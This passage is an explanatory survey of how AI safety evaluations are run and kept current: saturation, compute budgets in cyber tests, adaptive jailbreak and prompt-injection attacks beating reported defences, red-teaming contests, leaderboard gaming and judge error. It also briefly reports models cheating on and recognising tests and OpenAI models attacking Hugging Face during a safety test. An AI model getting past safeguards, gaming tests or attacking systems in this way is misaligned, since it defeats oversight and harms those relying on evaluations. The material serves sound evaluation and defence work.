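*S* = exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₅)² / *E*²), where *E*² = [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*.

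The index is close to 1 when the top scores are almost level and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated sampling error. The usual formula divides by *n*, but they divided by √*n* to stop a few very large test sets from dominating the results. On a 400-question test with top scores of 92% and 88%, their formula gives a saturation score of 0.84, which is high, while the usual formula gives 0.03, which they would class as low. When they tried the usual formula on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the count.

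Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that hiding the test questions does not prevent saturation, but their sample included only four benchmarks with hidden questions, too few to establish this.

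Saturation can be good news, because if every leading model gets nearly everything right on a sound test, the models have probably learned the task. On a test of dangerous abilities, however, a top score shows only the minimum a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The longest task in its test takes an expert 12 hours. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, so AISI could not estimate with any precision how much longer a task they could complete.

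AISI got even these estimates only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate the figure, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI was therefore measuring the models below their full capability.

### Better elicitation

A model that fails a task may succeed with better tools or more computing time. The research group Epoch AI found that scores on SWE-bench Verified depended as much on the software around the model, which lets it run commands and keep track of its work, as on the model's own ability.

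A test's result also depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. No model AISI tested could finish the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 2.5 million would have recorded a failure every time. Because long tasks need more tokens, a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the ones that matter most for safety.

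AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the compute a model could use added about the same amount of progress, and performance did not level off within the range tested. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the highest score they have seen is the most a model can do.

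The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of a large budget. The length of hacking task that the best models could complete doubled every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of the tasks.

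A report that a model failed at 2.5 million tokens remains accurate for that budget. But an attacker with more money could get further with the same weights today, and an ordinary attacker could do so once tokens become cheaper. Testers who certify a model for a dangerous ability should therefore state the budget and software they used, and a large rise in what attackers can afford is a reason to retest the old model.

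### New attacks

Researchers in image recognition learned early that a robustness claim can become badly outdated. A change to an image that is too small for most people to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Developers of defences against such changes report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, which is misleadingly high if the attack is weak.

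In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four automatic attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most from leading conferences, without tuning it to any particular defence. Of the 49 models with no random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the worst case, robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. All nine results for defences that rely on randomness were also lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

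The models had not changed, and AutoAttack used about as much computing power as the original tests had on average, so the drop came mainly from better attacks. Some claims held up well. A 2018 model trained on attacked images fell only from 47% to 44%. In the single case where AutoAttack did not lower the reported figure, the developers had themselves run an attack that used far more computing power, and the two results differed by 0.03 points. The result of a thorough first test can therefore stay accurate, but even AutoAttack's results are only upper limits on robustness. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of this research, Talluri (2026) cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

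Five years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. The paper examined 12 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many had tested with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

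For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with attacks adapted to it. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, it rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario used to compare them with an automated search. The search broke 69%, so an evaluator who repeated only that would have missed nearly a third.

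These rates do not measure an ordinary user's chance of success. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, who in some tests could also see the filter's confidence in each decision. They tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how much effort it took. They still consider filters worth having because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

### Vassilev's impossibility argument

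Defenders can respond to each new attack with a new rule or filter. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that they can never finish doing this, because no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. He uses "guardrails" broadly, for everything from filters to a model's safety training.

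The argument has three main premises. Guardrails are computer programs, so they can establish that a statement is true only by verifying a proof of it. Prompts can be any length. And every policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs. The relevant statement is "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

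Suppose the guardrails could prove the statement for one of these prompts. A programmer could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the guardrails accept a proof. The program consists of a fixed piece of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed code takes 10,000 bits and *n* is one million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. Yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails cannot prove the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

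Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy goes further than the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that can output a prompt, and a filter can recognise a harmful prompt without knowing that length. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts in the proof as ones that the policy blocks. A theorem that rules out robust guardrails must require the system to be useful, because a useless system that refused every prompt would let no attack through. Vassilev's proof has no such requirement. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related impossibility theorem about gatekeeping AI agents, but that theorem is about the opposite error, failing to approve something safe.

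Vassilev offers a second version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a finite list could in principle cover them all, but Vassilev argues that no organisation has the resources to go through them. That is surely true, though it is a practical point that does not depend on Gödel's work. The best support for it comes from experiments like those of Nasr and colleagues, and from the many ways people can phrase a harmful request.

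Even a flawless version of the theorem would establish only that a successful attack exists, whether finding it takes ten minutes or a million years. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find one, so defenders can still make attackers' work harder. In a statement that NIST published in June 2026, Vassilev says the aim is to reach a point where finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. To get there, Vassilev recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

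Whether a developer has reached that state depends on how much effort an attack takes, which neither Vassilev nor Nasr and colleagues measured. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete exploit from that model alone, which is evidence of the effort required, though only for one team and its methods. That effort can also fall suddenly, because a second attacker does not have to repeat the first one's search. Vassilev warns that after hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness in another system soon afterwards.

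## How continuous adversarial evaluation is run

Attackers share what they find, so a tester's list of known attacks starts to go out of date as soon as the tester finishes it. A continuous programme repeats the search for attacks on a schedule, or each time a developer releases a model, and publishes a new result. Existing programmes differ in who supplies the attacks, how much the organisers keep secret and how often they repeat the search.

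### One cycle, step by step

A 2025 contest illustrates most of the steps. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security, ran it from 8 March to 6 April, with sponsorship from AISI and several large developers. The targets were AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a shop's order system to carry out tasks. The organisers describe the contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

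The evaluator first writes down what counts as a failure and which model version is under test. Gray Swan's organisers built 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. In one of them, the attacker tries to make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers. If the version is not fixed and a provider alters a hosted model halfway through a round, the early and late attempts target different models, and the final score is not an accurate measure of either one.

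The evaluator then gathers new attacks. In the contest, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts in a month for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers added new scenarios every week and rewarded participants for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Programs can make attempts more cheaply and at any hour, but they miss attacks that people find, as the automated search by Nasr and colleagues did. Human attackers choose where to spend their time, so a scenario that is dull or pays badly may look safe because few people tried it.

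Each reported success has to be verified. In the contest, an automated judge ruled first, and participants could appeal to human experts. The final count was more than 62,000 successes.

The evaluator also has to remove duplicates. Rewards for quantity encourage people to reuse one good attack with small changes, and the researchers found groups of nearly identical prompts that worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. To find these groups, they converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings pointed in the same direction. This method requires a cut-off for how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates. If the cut-off is too high, copies stay in and a model with one weakness appears to have hundreds, but if it is too low, the evaluator discards attacks that share wording but work differently.

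To make a reusable test, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of scenario and model. This left 4,700 attacks across 22 models, out of a possible 4,840, so the great majority of pairings must have supplied all five.

The evaluator next runs the new attacks against every model, along with a core set kept from earlier rounds. Repeating the core set shows whether an old weakness has returned and lets the evaluator compare scores between rounds. Every model should face the same attacks, the same number of times, with the same settings, which an open contest cannot guarantee. OpenAI's o3 joined one such contest late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because participants had weeks of practice by then.

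The score depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. About 3.4% of the attempts in the contest succeeded. The organisers' main measure divides successes by user sessions, in which a participant could try repeatedly, and comes to 12.7%. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of target behaviour, which the organisers report as a rate of 100%. The session rate was 5.7% for attacks that participants typed to the agent and 27.1% for attacks hidden in material that the agent read, so a different mix of the two would have changed the average without any change in the models.

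When the organisers replayed the 4,700 attacks against 19 models, a single attempt produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the contest. A buyer can learn much more from success rates at several numbers of attempts than from one average.

Finally, the evaluator retires attacks that have leaked or no longer distinguish between models, then repeats the process. The organisers planned to use their 4,700 attacks for a private leaderboard and to refresh it through further contests. Leaks are hard to detect because the evaluator must send the attacks to a hosted model to test it, and the provider can record them. An unpublished test is therefore only partly secret from the companies being evaluated, unless they agree not to keep or use the prompts.

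### How existing programmes differ

The idea is older than ChatGPT. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a website where people wrote examples that a target model would misclassify but another person would not. The second condition stops attackers from winning with sentences nobody could understand. The site began with four language tasks, and by 2022 groups from Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Sheffield and Facebook were using it to collect difficult examples of hate speech, according to *Dynatask* (2022). The owners of one task used only the leaderboard and had not yet collected any new examples. A platform for continuous testing can thus end up hosting fixed tests if nobody writes new examples.

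LiveBench, a test of general ability without attackers, replaces that work with a schedule. Its questions come from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, scientific papers and datasets, and a program can check every answer. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace a sixth of the questions every month, so that the whole test would be replaced in about six months, and to keep the newest sixth private for a month. Their first update added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000, a little less than the planned sixth. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, drew on LiveBench results for 58 models available by May 2026.

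AILuminate is closer to a certificate. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, designed it to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to bad financial advice. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 that stay secret for the official test. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to check whether a model does suspiciously better on prompts that have been in use longer.

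The grades are relative. If *S* is the percentage of a system's answers that break the rules, AILuminate divides it by the percentage for a reference system:

*S*\* = *S*(tested system) / *S*(reference system).

A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", between 1.5 and 3 earns "Fair", and 3 or more earns "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit, 0.1% of answers. The reference combines the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 1% of its answers is "Very Good" against a reference of 2%. If small open models improve and the reference falls to 0.6%, the chatbot drops to "Fair" with the same answers.

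MLCommons requires developers who publish a result from a superseded version of the benchmark to call it "obsolete". They must also present a system as untested if they have changed it since the test, even if they only added a new system prompt. Few other programmes treat configuration changes so strictly.

Version 1.0 of AILuminate does not simulate an expert attacker, but a separate jailbreak test does to some extent, using 1,200 text prompts and a secret set of attacks. MLCommons reports that 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack in the test's draft version 0.5. It planned to finish version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026 but still listed the test as a draft in June. The secret attacks may also be too easy for models to resist. Ghosh and colleagues report that in an early study for the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval let a program adapt its prompts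 to the model under test, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, scores models by the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. Its team broke known jailbreaks into components, built a program that recombines them, and used several hundred thousand prompts to search for universal ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) reports costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

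A price is easier to interpret than a success rate, and it is relevant to Vassilev's aim of making attacks too expensive. But this price is for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little expertise. For some models, skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI says the result does not certify that a model is safe. In its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it promises to add new models as they appear and to revise the method periodically. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since July, so readers need to check which version a price refers to.

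In a bug bounty, a developer offers outsiders a reward for each valid attack they report, without organizing the testing into rounds. The offer usually stays open, and reports can arrive at any time, including the day after an unannounced change to the model. A bounty doesn't produce an attack success rate, because nobody counts the failed attempts. A month without reports could mean that the model is robust, or that the reward is too low to interest anyone who could break it.

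Developers can also run automated attacks on their own released models. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 by having a second model attack it, and a company could repeat this kind of test every night. Running the test through the live product, as Anthropic's continuous quality tests are meant to do, covers the filters and the current system prompt as well as the weights. When an attack appears in real traffic, the developer can turn it into a new test item within hours. These tests help the developer fix the model, but they give buyers little to rely on because outsiders seldom see the items or the results.

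| Programme | Refresh | What stays secret | Source of attacks or questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench | New rounds when task owners collect data | Varies by task | People who try to fool a model | A second person must get the example right |
| LiveBench | Planned monthly, one sixth at a time | Newest sixth, for a month | Recent publications and generated puzzles | Program checks against known answers |
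| AILuminate 1.0 | New versions, with reserve prompts in between | Official prompts and details of the judge | Contractors | Several models act as a jury, people check a sample |
| Gray Swan contest | Through further contests | Attacks on the private leaderboard | Almost 2,000 participants | Automated judge, human appeals |
| AI Security Leaderboard | As new models appear | Some attacks | Program that recombines known methods | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
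| Bug bounty | Open at all times | Usually the attacks | Anyone who wants the reward | Developer verifies each report |
| Developer's own automated tests | As often as the developer likes | Usually everything | Programs and live traffic | Mostly automated |

### Comparing one round with the next

If a model's attack success rate rises from 10% in March to 20% in June, the model may have become weaker, the attackers may have improved, the evaluator may have chosen harder scenarios, or the scoring may have changed. ARC Prize runs a benchmark of puzzle games that compares models with human players. On 14 April 2026, it replaced the second-best human with the median human as its baseline, raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times that baseline, and updated several of the games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Any of these changes could alter the score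 of an unchanged model.

One remedy is to run old models on the new test. White and colleagues did this with LiveBench and found that models present in every round scored about 1.2% lower on the latest questions than on the original ones. Since the models were the same, the test had probably become harder, as one would expect when the organisers prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation above 0.997 between one round and the next, but this is limited evidence of stability because more than five sixths of the questions were the same in both rounds.

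The retained core provides a second link between rounds. Testing specialists call such repeated questions anchor items. Suppose an evaluator keeps a copy of an old open-weight model, A, and compares it with a new model, B. Old attacks succeed against A 20% of the time and against B 10% of the time. Fresh attacks succeed 40% of the time against A and 38% against B. B looks twice as robust as A on the old attacks but is barely better on the fresh ones, so its developer has probably trained it to resist the known attacks without making it much safer in general. The evaluator can also compare A with itself. Neither A nor the old attacks have changed, so if their success rate rises from 20% in the last round to 27% in this one, the evaluator should look for a fault in the set-up or the judge before publishing anything. Statistical tests are needed to judge whether a gap of a few points is more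 than chance.

These remedies have limits. Providers withdraw old versions of hosted models, so the comparison model usually has to be an open-weight one. If almost every attack succeeds against that model, its results reveal little about whether the new attacks are harder. Reusing attacks can also favour later models. Each of Gray Swan's 4,700 attacks worked on a model in the contest, and attacks generally succeed most often against the model they were written for. A later model may do better on the collection simply because nobody has attacked it yet. A fair comparison requires similar effort to develop new attacks against the later model.

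A programme can also avoid the problem by comparing models only within a round. Each LiveBench release fixes its tasks and scoring, as Epoch AI points out, so all the models in that release take the same test. According to the instructions in Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, anyone can rerun a release by giving its date, although a new type of task may break the code. Artificial Analysis gives its tests version numbers and keeps a list of the ones it has retired. In October 2026 that list had 14 entries, while Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* named nine tests in the current index. Readers who want a trend over several years have to assemble it from tests that only partly overlap.

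### Gaming a running leaderboard

Constantly renewing a test makes it harder to memorise, but companies can still exploit the way a leaderboard works. The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The organisers use the votes to calculate a score for each model. The difference between two models' scores gives the chance that users will prefer one to the other. The Arena measures popularity rather than resistance to attack, but the weaknesses researchers found there could affect any continuous programme.

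In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would on average have been about two standard errors above their true level by chance. The variants presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real, but readers could not tell how much. The Arena also did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

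Companies also get data from taking part. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Each removal takes away a reference point for comparing newer models with older ones.

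Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and felt that its model had received too few votes. They disclose this and acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying a model before release. They recommend that the organisers publish every score, including those of private variants, limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time, and list every model they remove. A public record of all submissions would address selective reporting regardless of the researchers' motives.

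Adversarial testing is partly meant to help developers repair the weaknesses that testers find. A model that resists last month's attacks is safer against anyone who copies them. However, repairing only the test items can leave the model vulnerable to similar attacks. AILuminate's rules discourage tuning that raises the score without making the system safer, but detecting such tuning requires new attacks of the same general kind.

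Keeping test items secret helps, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks that arise when evaluators hide some or all of their method. OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they were open to inspection. Outsiders cannot audit a secret test in this way, so a secret programme needs an auditor whom both the developers and the public trust.

### Judges that make mistakes

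No team of people can read 1.8 million conversations, so large programmes rely on models to judge the answers. The judge in MLCommons' draft jailbreak test called 17.1% of the harmful answers safe and 29.7% of the safe answers harmful. If those rates held for every kind of answer, and *v* were the true share of harmful answers, the judge would report

*r* = 0.829*v* + 0.297(1 − *v*) = 0.297 + 0.532*v*.

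A model that gave harmful answers 10% of the time would score 35.0%, and one that did so 20% of the time would score 40.3%. The judge's mistakes would therefore reduce the difference between them from 10 percentage points to 5.3. MLCommons considers the error rates too high for decisions with serious consequences.

Changes in a judge's error rates are a bigger problem for a continuous programme than constant errors, which affect every round alike. If the evaluator replaced this judge with one that called only 25% of safe answers harmful, the first model's score would fall from 35.0% to 30.8%, and the model would seem to have improved. The same can happen when the judge is a hosted model and its provider updates it. Even a frozen judge can become less accurate if new models phrase their answers in ways it handles badly.

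An evaluator can guard against drift by having the judge score the same set of human-labelled answers in every round. When a new judge replaces an old one, both should score the same round once so that readers can see how much the change affects the scores. The evaluator also has to check the judge separately on each kind of attack. MLCommons (2026) warns, based on its work on a newer method for jailbreak tests, that an average error rate can hide systematic blind spots. A judge that does well on plain requests may miss harmful content in answers written in code or another language, and attackers will shift to whatever the judge misses if a leaderboard rewards them for it.

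### Costs and capacity

In July 2026, evaluators told the news site Axios that they were falling behind. Computing costs were rising because harder tests take longer to run. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use, and they had less time to test before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He added that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them, which makes it difficult to know how they would behave in ordinary use.

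New test items can be expensive too. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's head, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the market, where the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. A flaw also loses its value as a test once the software's maker repairs it or a description appears online. A fixed benchmark involves this expense once, while continuous evaluation involves it every time new items are needed.

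Human attackers cost less when they compete for prizes than when they are hired as professional testers. Gray Swan's prize fund came to less than 10 cents per attempt and under $3 per success, excluding staff, computing and the time of everyone who won nothing. Repeating Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of work on Fable 5.1 every month for ten models would take 8,880 hours a year, or about five people working full time, and would cover only one kind of risk.

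Programmes therefore limit how much they test. LiveBench covers only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models and limits new questions to about 200 a month. Others could run automated attacks every week and save human testers for major releases. These savings may reduce quality, though. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images as well as text, observes that costs have climbed steeply as tests have moved from recognising objects to open-ended tasks, while the scores have often become less reliable.

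Demand for outside testing may grow faster than evaluators' capacity. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should take place during training, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before its release. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during a safety test that July supports his argument. But testing during training would give evaluators many more versions to test when they already struggle to test the released ones.

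### The case for scheduled, one-off tests

An evaluator with limited money has to choose between one deep test and many shallow ones. Some failures appear only after a long search, as in AISI's network exercise, or when skilled testers split up an attack, as Trajectory Labs did. Evaluators who report every week will tend to choose tests they can afford to run weekly. These tests could miss both kinds of failure each time, and repeating shallow tests that all miss the same failures adds little.

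One-off tests are also easier to repeat. Another laboratory can rerun a fixed set of prompts on a fixed model file and check the result. Nobody can rerun the Gray Swan contest, because the participants now know more than they did in March 2025. MLCommons designed its newer method for jailbreak tests around reproducibility. The method sorts attacks by how they work and assigns each one to exactly one category. MLCommons says much existing testing relies on informal collections of attacks, so two organisations may both claim to have tested for jailbreaks when they used almost none of the same attacks. An auditor can also find out exactly what a fixed test covers.

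This makes results comparable. A buyer choosing between two models wants to know how they did on the same test with the same effort, and cares less about which one attackers concentrated on last week.

A regulator who blocks a product, or a court that decides whether a developer took reasonable care, also has to refer to a particular version, standard and date. The developer must be able to find out what the standard was and challenge the result. If a score changes every week, each side can pick the week that suits it. A rolling programme may also give developers a reason to delay, since they can always respond to a bad result by saying that the next round will be better.

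These are good reasons to keep fixed tests, but a continuous programme can offer most of the same advantages if it publishes each round as a dated release, archives the attacks and the model's answers, and lets an auditor inspect them. They are weaker reasons to trust an old result. AILuminate, for example, is a fixed test, but under its own rules a system counts as untested after its system prompt changes. A regulator could likewise base a decision on one deep, dated test and treat a serious new attack found by a cheaper, continuous test as grounds for reopening it.

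## Detecting a change and measuring its extent

A new attack that works is clear evidence against an old result, but often the evidence is weaker. If a failure rate rises from 2% in March to 3% in June, the model could have changed or the rise could be due to chance. Telling which requires knowing how much scores vary when nothing has changed and how often the evaluator has checked.

### Noise between identical runs

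A sampling setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable ones more likely. Evaluators who run the same prompts twice at an ordinary temperature will get different answers. In Fraser and colleagues' study of 150 fine-tuned copies, one Llama model refused a request to abuse Asian students and rebuked the user, but in another run it wrote xenophobic remarks about the students. When the researchers gave the same model their 440 unsafe requests five times, fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals' did, enough to affect how a researcher would interpret a single run.

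Training results also depend on chance, through the random seed, which fixes choices such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, two copies of Llama-3.2-1B were trained for four passes through the Dolly dataset and differed only in their seed. One carried out 73% of the unsafe requests and the other 82%, a gap of about 40 requests. Testing with more prompts would not remove this gap, because the copies are different models. An evaluator assessing one released model has to test only that model, but a developer who claims that a training method is safe needs several training runs to show it.

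Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly alters the rounding in the calculations, which can tip a close choice between two tokens. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between repeated runs at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. Three may still be too few, since *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates kept shifting as the researchers collected more answers to the same prompts.

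*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measured how often an unchanged model's answers differ when only the batch size changes. The table shows the results for two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model judged the refusals, factual answers and chat replies, and the researchers did not check its error rate against human judgments.

| Type of answer | Share that changed |
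|---|---|
| Choice of option on multiple-choice questions | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| Refusing or complying with an unsafe request | 0.3% to 1.0% |
| Short factual answers | 4.6% to 5.2% |
| Final answers to school mathematics problems | 4.0% to 6.8% |
| Substance of replies in open-ended chat | 11.4% to 21.4% |

These figures count changed answers, not changed scores, and a score stays the same if as many answers improve as get worse. The figures still limit what comparing individual answers can show. If 1% of a model's refusal decisions differ between March and June, a different batch size might fully explain it.

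### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator gives *n* different prompts to each of two versions, whose true failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The standard formula for the number of prompts per version is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The two *z* values come from the normal distribution and express how much error the evaluator will accept. With a significance level of 5%, an unchanged model causes a false alarm in 5% of tests, and *z*₁ is 1.96. With a power of 80%, the test detects a real change of the stated size 80% of the time, and *z*₂ is 0.84. To tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 3%, the evaluator therefore needs

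*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 prompts per version.

With 1,000 prompts per version, the power is only about 30%, so the evaluator would miss the change about seven times in ten. Smaller changes take many more prompts to detect, with about 13,800 per version needed to tell 2% from 2.5%.

A statistically significant result shows that the failure rate probably changed but leaves the size of the change uncertain. If an old version fails 80 of 4,000 prompts and a new one fails 120, the estimated increase is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The failure rate may have risen only slightly or nearly doubled, and an evaluator who reports only that it rose from 2% to 3% hides this uncertainty.

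A result of zero failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A developer who reports no failures in 300 trials has therefore shown that the rate is probably below 1%, but a rate just under 1% is still high if attackers can make thousands of attempts.

All of this assumes independent trials. Asking 380 prompts ten times each produces 3,800 answers, but they contain less information than answers to 3,800 different prompts, because some prompts nearly always make the model fail and others almost never do. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 3,800 answers contain about as much information as 3,800 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 690 independent ones. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering over Korean policy reports, follows Miller's 2024 recommendations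 to calculate standard errors that account for such clusters and to compare systems question by question.

The second recommendation can save a lot of work. If both versions receive the same prompts, only the prompts on which exactly one of them fails reveal a difference. Let *b* be the share of prompts on which only the old version fails and *c* the share on which only the new one fails. The number of prompts needed is then

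*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²] / (*c* − *b*)².

Suppose both versions fail on 1.6% of prompts, only the old one fails on 0.4% and only the new one fails on 1.4%. The failure rates are still 2% and 3%, but about 1,400 shared prompts are now enough to detect the change. The reduction depends on how much the failures overlap. If the two versions' failures were independent, the evaluator would again need about 3,800 prompts.

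The statistician Quinn McNemar described this kind of comparison in 1947. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses it to reduce the number of answers that people have to check. When two versions give the same answer, right or wrong, that answer cannot contribute to a difference in accuracy. If they disagree on only 0.5% of inputs, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than half a percentage point, and nobody needs to check any answers. In experiments with 785 pairs of old and new models, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any checking. When checking was necessary, the evaluator needed a median of 327 checked answers to reach a decision, compared with 2,906 when picking answers at random.

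The method suits classifiers and multiple-choice tests, where it is clear whether two answers match. Two versions of a chatbot seldom give the same reply word for word, so there would be few agreements to skip. Balachandran's guarantee also does not cover open-ended replies scored by a judge. The largest language model in the experiments had 1.4 billion weights.

### Why repeated tests mislead

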